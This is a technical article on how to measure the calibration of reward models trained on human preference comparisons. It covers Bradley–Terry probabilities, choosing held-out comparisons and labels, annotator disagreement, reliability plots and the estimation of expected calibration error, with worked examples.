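# Calibration of reward models trained on human preference comparisons, and how it changes with model and dataset size

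## What a reward model predicts and what calibration means

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that gives a piece of text a numerical score. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for steering a language model towards outputs that people like. People compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns from their choices, and the developers then train the language model (the "policy") to produce outputs with higher scores. The difference between two outputs' scores can be converted into a predicted probability that a person will prefer one to the other. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people make each choice. For example, among pairs where it gives one output a 70% chance of being preferred, people choose that output about 70% of the time. Researchers have measured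 how well calibrated reward models are, and whether larger models and more training data improve their calibration.

### Comparisons and scores

A comparison consists of one prompt, two outputs and a record of which output a person chose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models from the AI company Anthropic. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate task where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They also marked how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices, so their data contain no ties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper that brought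 this approach to deep reinforcement learning, used one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a choice for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

Turning a language model into a reward model requires only one change to its architecture, replacing the last layer, which produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied the weights of a pretrained model and replaced that layer with a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs a single real number. They then trained the whole network on comparisons between summaries. The resulting model takes a prompt and one output and returns a score, r. It scores each output separately, so its comparison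 of outputs A and B depends only on r(A) and r(B).

### From score differences to probabilities

The usual route from two scores to a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists reward models of this type as the most common kind. The formula is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

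Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the second form, which depends only on the score difference Δ.

| Score difference Δ | Predicted preference probability | Odds | Probability after doubling all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 99.8% |

Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

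The formula makes a fairly strong assumption about people. Because each output has a single score, score differences add up, so if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real choices need not follow this rule, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes at a constant rate no matter how much better one output is. Their predicted probability is 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%, whereas the plain formula predicts 99.8% for a score difference of 6.

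### Log loss and the scale of the scores

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the formula. In practice this means minimising the log loss, averaged over n comparisons:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A comparison contributes 0.13 to the sum if the person chose the output that scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if they chose the one that scores 2 points lower. If the scores are equal, it contributes 0.69 whichever output the person chose. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

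Log loss also makes it reasonable to hope for calibration. Suppose people choose A in a share q of the pairs in some group, and the model gives A the same probability p in every one of those pairs. The average loss is then −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is zero exactly where p = q, so predicting the true choice frequency minimizes the loss. During training, the loss is computed on the training data, so this argument does not guarantee calibration on held-out data, meaning comparisons kept out of training for testing.

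Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change the predicted preference probabilities, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt. A single score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning as a probability, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against using single scores as a measure of confidence. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, includes ensembles that measure uncertainty by the spread of their members' scores for the same output. If each member learns a different constant, the spread partly reflects those arbitrary offsets, so the researchers add a penalty that pulls all scores towards zero.

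Multiplying every score by a factor a changes the prediction to σ(aΔ), and the last column of the table shows the result for a = 2. This matters because researchers often rescale scores before reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, normalised theirs to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Shifting the mean doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, but changing the standard deviation does, so anyone who wants to test those probabilities needs the scores from before normalisation.

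### Calibration and accuracy

Nobody can check a forecast of 73% against a single choice, since the person either picked A or did not. Chess ratings get round this by repetition, and so do public leaderboards where chatbots compete for votes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model. In reward-model data a given output typically takes part in one comparison. The test therefore has to pool different pairs that received the same forecast, and the formal definition of calibration does just that:

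P(A chosen | predicted probability that A is preferred = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

*RewardUQ* uses this definition, which carries over from work on ordinary classifiers. In *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), the same condition is the two-item case of a more general theory about predicted rankings.

Calibration is a weaker property than it may sound because it is measured over pooled pairs. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance that people will choose A for every pair in a group. If people choose A 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half, the average is 70% and the model is calibrated on the group, even though it is wrong about every pair. Calibration is also relative to a particular population of prompts, outputs and people. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes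 this point about language models that stand in for human judges. Their calibration on a reference set of comparisons does not guarantee calibration on a different set that an algorithm has selected for labelling.

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen output has the higher score. It is the figure most people quote for a reward model, but a model can be accurate and poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

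Consider first a model that gives every output the same score. Its forecast is always 50%. If the order of the two outputs is random, people choose the one labelled A half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and it is useless. (The random order matters. In a file that always lists the chosen output first, "A" wins every time and the same model looks badly wrong.)

Doubling all of a well-calibrated model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged, because every difference keeps its sign. But where the model used to forecast 73%, it now forecasts 88%, while people still choose the favoured output 73% of the time. The log loss on those pairs rises from 0.58 to 0.66. Tripling the scores instead raises it to 0.86, well above the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%, even though accuracy on these pairs is still 73%.

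Thies and colleagues tested reward models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model has to pick the best of four responses, and found that better-calibrated models tended to score higher. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, possibly because one small error in these tasks can ruin an otherwise good response.

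A model is overconfident where its predictions are further from 50% than the choice frequencies are, and underconfident where they are closer. The doubled model is overconfident because it predicts 88% where the frequency is 73% or, with the order of each pair reversed, 12% where the frequency is 27%. Halving a calibrated model's scores makes it underconfident, so it predicts 62% for those pairs. A model can be overconfident in one range of predictions and underconfident in another.

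### Why the probabilities matter

When the scores serve as training rewards, their scale determines how strongly they influence the policy. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Bai and colleagues argue that if the scores are calibrated, a policy that robustly reaches a given reward should win against a reference model at a predictable rate. They add that this requires the crowdworkers to represent the users well and the scores to stay within the range that the calibration test covered.

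Even then, forecasting a win rate requires averaging probabilities, not scores. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), three outputs have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and Bradley–Terry describes people's choices among them exactly. A policy that produces the first output two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always produces the third output has a lower average score, 0.69, yet it wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the first policy.

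Sun and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and that inaccurate probabilities do not harm the optimisation. That seems right for picking the best of several candidate outputs, where only the order counts. It is less convincing for training a policy whose outputs vary, because a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can still change which policy has the higher average. In the example with three outputs, replacing each score with the output's chance of beating the first policy keeps the outputs in the same order but reverses the order of the two policies.

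### Other meanings of the word

Thies and colleagues remark that "calibration" has several senses in the RLHF literature, and two of them are easy to confuse with agreement between forecasts and choices. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the "calibrated reward" of an output as the probability that it outscores a random output from the starting policy for the same prompt, with ties counting half. This is a percentile rank. They drew 100 outputs for each of ten prompts and plotted scores against ranks, without using any human choices. They concluded from the points' distance from the diagonal that reward models are typically miscalibrated. Doubling all the scores leaves every calibrated reward unchanged but would spoil the forecasts of a model that predicted choices well. A model with perfect forecasts could also fail the rank test, because Bradley–Terry does not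 require scores to spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The other sense concerns answers that come with a statement of confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and appended a random confidence rating, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, whether it was the good or the bad answer in its original pair. This scoring bias might well make predictions of human choices worse too, but the experiment does not measure that. The calibration error that Leng and colleagues report is for the policy, and compares its stated confidence with how often its answers are correct.

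Gleave and Irving, at UC Berkeley and DeepMind, published the first measurements of language reward models' calibration as formally defined, comparing predicted probabilities with human choices, in March 2022. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs in April.

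## Choosing the comparisons and human labels to test against

The same reward model can be well calibrated on one set of comparisons and poorly calibrated on another, because calibration depends on the prompts, outputs and people in the test.

### Which comparisons to hold out

The safest way to keep the test separate from training is to hold out whole prompts, because annotators often produce many comparisons from a single prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. People ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. If the training data shows that A beat B and B beat C, the ranking guarantees that A beat C, so testing on A and C reveals little about new prompts. The comparisons from each ranking were so closely related that the reward model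 overfitted in a single epoch (one pass through the data) when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. They split their data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set. In Bai and colleagues' chat data, a conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the later ones repeat the earlier turns, so it makes sense to hold out whole conversations.

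The test pairs should be new but otherwise resemble the training pairs, including in how hard they are to judge, because testing mostly on easy pairs reveals little about calibration on close ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy, and about 80% when a person had written one of the two.

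Filtering is risky for the same reason. When choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues kept only the validation labels (each one person's recorded choice) that annotators had given with high confidence. That is reasonable for picking the most accurate model, but in a calibration test it would remove many of the close comparisons, push the choice frequencies away from 50% and make a calibrated model look underconfident.

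Measuring calibration also takes more test data than measuring accuracy, because the tester has to divide the comparisons into bins, each with its own sampling error. Bai and colleagues' main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons. Their standard split, 95% for training and 5% for testing, would leave about 7,000 for the test. To get better statistics on calibration, they used a 65/35 split, which leaves about 49,000. The model then trains on almost a third fewer comparisons, which matters if the question is how calibration changes with dataset size. Related comparisons also provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because all 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine responses reflect one person's reading of one prompt.

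Measured calibration also depends on how the tester handles ties. Suppose people judge 100 pairs for which a model predicts 70%. They call 20 of them ties and choose the favoured output in 56 of the other 80. If the tester drops the ties, as Bai and colleagues did with the weakest preferences, the choice frequency is 56/80 = 70% and the model is calibrated. If each tie counts as half a choice, as in Christiano and colleagues' data, the frequency is 66% and the model is overconfident. Both figures are legitimate, but the first describes only people who have a preference, while the second includes the undecided and splits them evenly between the two outputs. The simplest policy is to treat ties in the test as in training, and to report how many there were.

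### One label per pair or several

Most preference datasets have a single label for most pairs. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, usually collected only one per pair to cover as many comparisons as possible. One label per pair is enough for a binned test. Suppose the model predicts 70% for every pair in a bin, and let qᵢ be the share of people who would choose the favoured output in pair i. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, the expected choice frequency is the average of the qᵢ, which is the quantity that calibration compares with 70%. A label on a new pair adds more information about this average than a second label on a pair that already has one.

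With enough data, a binned calibration test does not penalise a model for being correctly uncertain, even when the outcomes are binary, because it averages the outcomes before measuring their gap from the predictions. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, objects that binary outcomes do penalise such uncertainty, since a prediction of 0.51 is always about 0.5 away from an outcome of 0 or 1. However, in Leznik's own derivation, a perfect model's error shrinks to zero as binary data accumulate.

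One human label per pair is not enough to show whether the model's prediction for that pair is right. The table below compares two populations for which a model predicts 70% on every pair. The first is the earlier mixture of 90/10 and 50/50 pairs. In the second, 70% is right for every pair.

| | Every pair splits 70/30 | Half split 90/10, half 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice frequency with one label per pair | 70% | 70% |
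| Result of the binned test | Pass | Pass |
| How often two people agree on a pair | 58% | 66% |
| Error of the 70% prediction on each pair | 0 points | 20 points |

Two independent labels on a pair agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the true share of people who prefer one of the responses. This is 0.58 for a 70/30 pair, 0.82 for a 90/10 pair and 0.50 for an even one. A second label on each pair can therefore distinguish a set of 70/30 pairs from an equal mix of 90/10 and even pairs, which has an average agreement rate of 0.66. The variance of the true shares is half the excess agreement, (0.66 − 0.58)/2 = 0.04, so their standard deviation is 0.2, or 20 points.

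*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to X-rays that a model rates as 50% likely to need a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, and a tester with one doctor's opinion per scan cannot tell which. With k opinions per scan, the tester can estimate the first k moments of the distribution of true shares (the mean, then the variance, and so on). *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. A model predicts two people's answers to the same question and may look at one answer while predicting the other. If the model is calibrated on such pairs, then the more the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the further its original prediction was from the true shares.

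Single labels are enough to reveal the error if the tester already knows what separates the 90/10 pairs from the even ones. If the difference were output length, for example, a separate binned test for each length would reveal it. Two labels per pair reveal the error without that knowledge, but they don't show which pairs are 90/10 and which are even. Estimating the split for a single pair precisely takes many labels. If the true split is 70/30, ten labels give an estimate with a standard error of 14 points, and a hundred bring that below 5. A sensible compromise is a large test set with single labels plus a smaller pool of pairs that several annotators all label. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar for quality control, drawing 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a common pool.

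### Majority votes

When several people have labelled a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. A model that correctly predicts individual choices will then look underconfident. For example, if 70% of people prefer A, the model will predict A with 70% probability, but a majority of five random people will choose A 84% of the time. That figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

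Measuring calibration against the majority label can reverse a ranking of models when people disagree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a language task in which 100 people had judged each item, and the items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across bins of predictions, using the majority's answer as correct. A predictor that exactly reproduced the human vote shares had an error of 0.25, worse than an ordinary classifier's 0.14. Rescaling the classifier's outputs reduced its error to 0.03, although its predictions still differed from the human vote shares by 22 points on average.

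More data doesn't remove the error caused by testing against thresholded labels, because the labels themselves are the wrong target. In Leznik's simulation, a perfect model tested against these labels had an error of 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 examples. Leznik proposes using the average vote share in each bin instead, which amounts to counting individual votes.

### Whose choices count

A reward model predicts the choices of the people who labelled its training data, and there may be few of them. At one point about 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and acknowledge that their own instructions to the contractors also shaped the choices.

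Testing with the same annotators is the fairest check of what the model learned. Their preferences can still change over time, so Stiennon and colleagues included one standard kind of comparison in most batches to track any shifts. Preferences on these comparisons stayed mostly constant.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, because success shows only that the model fits those people's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators who had contributed training data and 69.6% for the others. They did not report calibration, but a model calibrated for the familiar annotators would have an average confidence of 72.4%, so on similar pairs judged by the new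 group it would be overconfident by about 3 points on average.

Bai and colleagues found a wider gap between their own judgments and their crowdworkers', agreeing with them only about 63% of the time on average. On a sample of about 320 test pairs, the reward model agreed most with the crowdworkers, as expected, and the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because the model's accuracy on it was several points below its usual level, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The 63% figure also doesn't prove that the two groups want different things, since the crowdworkers may have agreed with each other just as rarely.

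Agreement within a group is more directly useful, because it limits how confident a reward model should be. Ouyang and colleagues' training annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues' about 72%. At 73% agreement, a model that predicted every pair's true split would have an average confidence between 73% and 84% in the output it favours. The average would be 73% if some pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly split, and 84% if all pairs were equally lopsided. So if a reward model's average confidence on such data is 90%, we can tell it is overconfident without a calibration plot.

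### Pairs that people dispute

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Excluding slight preferences, annotators preferred different outputs in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of these disagreements came from ambiguous prompts or differences in taste, such as over length and format, and far fewer came from simple mistakes.

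The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models either on the majority's choice for each pair or on all the annotators' individual labels. The first four rows below give the average probability each model assigned to the output it favoured, and the last row gives its accuracy against individual annotators' labels.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
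|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagree | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

Comparing the last two rows gives a rough check of calibration. On MultiPref, the average confidence of the model trained on majority labels is about 10 points higher than its accuracy. For the model trained on all labels, the two are almost equal, though overconfidence in some bins can cancel out underconfidence in others.

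Yet that second model is almost as confident about pairs that annotators dispute (66.3%) as about pairs on which they agree (66.9%). This real-data result resembles the 70% example, in that the predictions are about right on average but do not separate clear cases from contested ones. When Zhang and colleagues used small score differences to detect disputed pairs, the results were slightly worse than chance on both datasets. They conclude that standard reward models are too decisive about disputed pairs. Their figures do not by themselves show miscalibration, because calibration groups pairs by the model's prediction, whereas the researchers grouped them by whether annotators agreed.

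### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, set a stricter standard that applies to each pair, and try to meet it with several reward functions instead of one. Each function votes for the output that it scores higher. The ensemble's prediction is the weighted share of votes,

p̂(A preferred to B) = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)],

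where the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and the bracket counts 1 if function j scores A higher and 0 otherwise. If 60% of annotators prefer A, functions with 60% of the weight should score A higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared gap between its vote share and the annotators' share, averaged over pairs, is at most ε. A constant 70% prediction in the population of 90/10 and 50/50 pairs passes the binned test but has an error of 0.04 by this measure. The size of the score differences is irrelevant here, since only their signs count.

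The main theorem is that an ensemble with on the order of 1/ε functions can always achieve this, however many annotators there are. A sampling argument shows why. If k annotators are drawn at random and each is given a reward function that reproduces their preferences, then on a pair where a share q of the population prefers A, the expected squared gap between the sample's share and q is q(1 − q)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so k = 1/(4ε) functions are enough. For a typical gap of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions suffice. The theorem assumes that a reward function can represent each annotator's preferences, and it doesn't provide a way to find the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard (in practice, intractable for large cases), even for a single prompt with all the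 true shares known.

They therefore built ensembles with a heuristic, adding one reward model at a time to correct the remaining error. On all four datasets they tried, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single function on held-out prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six. However, the single function had to predict either 0% or 100% for each pair. On a pair that splits 70/30, its squared error is at least 0.09, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% and have no error, so the experiment does not show that an ensemble beats a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model.

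Having few labels per comparison also inflates a model's measured error. With four annotators and a true split of 70/30, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.21/4, or about 0.05, because the observed share varies by chance. This excess is the same for every model, so it does not bias comparisons between models tested on the same labels.

### Correct answers and AI labels

Many benchmarks label one output as correct or better by some independent standard, and people do not always choose that output. On one such test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues' reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. The model also made three confident errors, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst of these, it strongly favoured a subtly wrong explanation of US presidential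 elections.

These predictions are bad by the benchmark's standard, but they may accurately reflect what people would choose. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If 80% of people would choose a polished but wrong answer, a model that predicts 80% is calibrated to human choices but badly wrong about correctness. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people had written the misleading answers while the model had trained only on machine-written text. Human votes on the same pairs would help decide between these explanations.

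Using an AI to label pairs makes repeated judgments cheap, but it again changes what the test measures. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each of 1,000 test pairs ten times, with a random persona each time, and treated the share of votes as the true preference. A low calibration error on these labels shows that a model predicts Gemini's votes well, but those votes may not split on the same pairs as people's. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs, it declared a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and in 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. That judge did not use personas, which might produce more realistic disagreement. One of Li and colleagues' models agreed with human annotators 73% of the time on a different dataset, but that figure measures accuracy, not calibration.

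## Drawing the reliability plot and computing the calibration error

Once the test comparisons are chosen, measuring calibration takes only a few lines of code. Interpreting the result is harder, because on a small test set even a perfectly calibrated model looks somewhat miscalibrated.

### From scores to a calibration error

The calculation starts from the reward model's raw scores, before any normalisation.

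1. Score both outputs of every held-out comparison and subtract one score from the other to get Δ.
2. Convert Δ to a predicted preference probability p = σ(Δ). The model's confidence in the output it favours is the larger of p and 1 − p, which equals σ(|Δ|).
3. Record whether the person chose the favoured output. If the scores are equal, count half a correct prediction.
4. Sort the comparisons into bins by confidence, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
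5. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and plot one against the other.
6. Average the gaps between them, weighting each bin by its size.

With nₖ of the n comparisons in bin k, the last step gives the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) · |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|.

If two outputs score 2.1 and 0.9, Δ is 1.2 and the model predicts the first with 77% confidence. The comparison goes into the 70–80% bin and counts as an error if the person picked the second output. Plotting each bin at its mean confidence is better than plotting it at its midpoint. Predictions in the 90–100% bin might average 98%, and plotting them at 95% would make a calibrated model look underconfident.

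Here is an invented test set of 1,000 comparisons.

| Confidence bin | Comparisons | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE | 95% range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.0060 | 0.49–0.61 |
| 60–70% | 250 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | 0.59–0.71 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.69–0.81 |
| 80–90% | 150 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.0105 | 0.79–0.91 |
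| 90–100% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.0090 | 0.91–0.99 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.043. Accuracy is below confidence in every bin, so the model is overconfident, and the gap widens as confidence rises. The difference between its average confidence (70.0%) and its overall accuracy (65.7%) equals the ECE only because all five gaps have the same sign. If the model were underconfident in some bins, the ECE would be larger than this difference.

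### Three forms of the plot

Gleave and Irving used these steps to draw a graph with ten bins. Confidence runs from 50% to 100% along the horizontal axis, and accuracy is on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The graph has separate lines for the training, validation and test comparisons, which were all summaries of Reddit posts. It also has a line for a set of news summaries, to show whether calibration on the training data carries over to other text.

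*RewardUQ* describes a plot that covers the full range from 0 to 1. It includes each comparison twice, once as A against B and once as B against A with the label reversed. A 95% prediction that people will choose A is also a 5% prediction that they will choose B, so the last bin of the example produces two points, (0.95, 0.86) and (0.05, 0.14). The graph is therefore symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident model's curve is S-shaped. Readers used to the half-range plot can easily misread this one, because a point above the diagonal in the left half means overconfidence.

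The third form puts the score difference on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's 2022 study of chat assistants plotted accuracy against Δ, the higher score minus the lower, and added the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) to show perfect calibration. The example's bins would lie at score differences of about 0.20, 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, each a little below the curve. This form spreads out confident predictions, since probabilities of 99% and 99.9% are almost indistinguishable on a probability axis but correspond to score differences of 4.6 and 6.9. The distinction matters when the scores are later used as training rewards.

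### Entering each pair in both orders

Preference datasets often list the chosen output first, which makes a full-range plot drawn straight from the file meaningless. If A is always the chosen output, every label is 1, so the choice frequency is 100% in every bin. The "calibration error" is then 1 minus the average probability the model gave to the chosen output. For the model in the example, this error is about 0.41.

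Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out that if the chosen output is always listed first, only a model that gives every chosen output a probability of 100% could have a calibration error of zero. They recommend entering each comparison in both orders, with the label 1 when the chosen output comes first and 0 when it comes second, as *RewardUQ* does. The half-range plot avoids this problem because it arranges each comparison by which output the model scores higher, regardless of which one the file lists first.

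Shen and colleagues add that the full-range and half-range forms give the same overall ECE, which is true if the bins are symmetric around 50% and none straddles it. Fifteen equal-width bins, a common choice in machine learning, don't meet this condition because the middle bin runs from 46.7% to 53.3%. Any comparison in that bin appears there twice, once with p and label 1 and once with 1 − p and label 0. The mean prediction and the choice frequency are therefore both exactly 50% whatever people chose, and the bin's measured error is always zero. Using an even number of equal-width bins avoids this problem.

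Randomly ordering each pair would also make the labels meaningful, but it would spread the same 1,000 comparisons over ten bins instead of five, making each point about 1.4 times as noisy.

Entering 1,000 comparisons in both orders produces 2,000 rows but adds no information, and the left half of the plot is a copy of the right. Error bars computed separately for each bin are still correct, because each bin contains as many rows as its counterpart in the half-range plot. But a calculation that treats all 2,000 rows as independent produces intervals about 30% too narrow. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on random resamples of the data, has to keep the two copies of each comparison together. If several comparisons share a prompt, resampling whole prompts is safer.

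### How much of the error is chance

The standard error of a bin's accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of comparisons in the bin. In the example, this is √(0.53 × 0.47/300) = 0.029 for the first bin and √(0.86 × 0.14/100) = 0.035 for the last. The first bin's gap of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error, so it is hardly evidence of miscalibration. The last bin's gap of 0.09 is 2.6 standard errors.

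To test whether a model is calibrated, it is better to calculate how much the accuracy would vary if the model were calibrated. Using the predicted probability in the formula leaves the first bin's standard error at 0.029 but reduces the last one's to √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.022, so the last gap is now 4.1 standard errors. The final column of the table gives the corresponding 95% ranges, and the top two bins fall outside theirs. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call such ranges around the diagonal consistency bands, and distinguish them from confidence bands, which surround the measured curve. Both kinds assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so related comparisons will make them too narrow.

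The ECE itself needs more care, because it adds up absolute gaps, and chance errors in different bins cannot cancel. In a calibrated model, the gap in bin k varies around zero with some standard error sₖ, and its average absolute size is √(2/π) · sₖ, or about 0.8sₖ. Weighting the five bins by size gives

0.8 × (0.3 × 0.0287 + 0.25 × 0.0302 + 0.2 × 0.0306 + 0.15 × 0.0292 + 0.1 × 0.0218) ≈ 0.023.

A perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.023 on this test by chance, more than half of the measured 0.043. The true error isn't necessarily the difference, 0.020, because chance adds less to the ECE when the real gaps are large. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulations based on image classifiers, where they knew the true error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes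 the ECE less reliable for comparing well-calibrated models.

The ECE of a calibrated model would vary between test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the measured value is 2.4 standard deviations above what chance would produce. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger than that, because the ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.043, which is 3.1 times its standard error of 0.014.

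The chance component shrinks slowly with more data, in proportion to 1/√n. With ten equally full bins and the example's mix of predictions, a calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.013 on 7,000 comparisons and 0.005 on 49,000, the approximate sizes of Anthropic's two test sets. In one of Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, detecting a 2% miscalibration took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable. They measured a root-mean-square gap, which gives large errors more weight than the ordinary ECE does.

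The part of a squared gap that is due to chance is easy to subtract. In each bin, the debiased estimator subtracts a(1 − a)/(n − 1), an estimate of the noise, from the squared gap. In the example, this lowers the weighted average of the squared gaps from 0.0024 to 0.0014, and the root-mean-square gap from 0.049 to 0.037. Roelofs and colleagues found that this estimator had less bias than the standard one, especially for well-calibrated models.

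### Where to put the bin edges

Equal-width bins are easy to read and group predictions in the same way for every model, but some may be nearly empty. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of comparisons, and they consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error in Roelofs and colleagues' simulations. The image classifiers in that study were often highly confident, so equal-width bins put most of the data in the top bin and left little for the others. The advantage of equal-count bins was smaller where confidence was less skewed, so it may be modest for reward models such as those of Zhang and colleagues, whose average confidence was only 65–76%.

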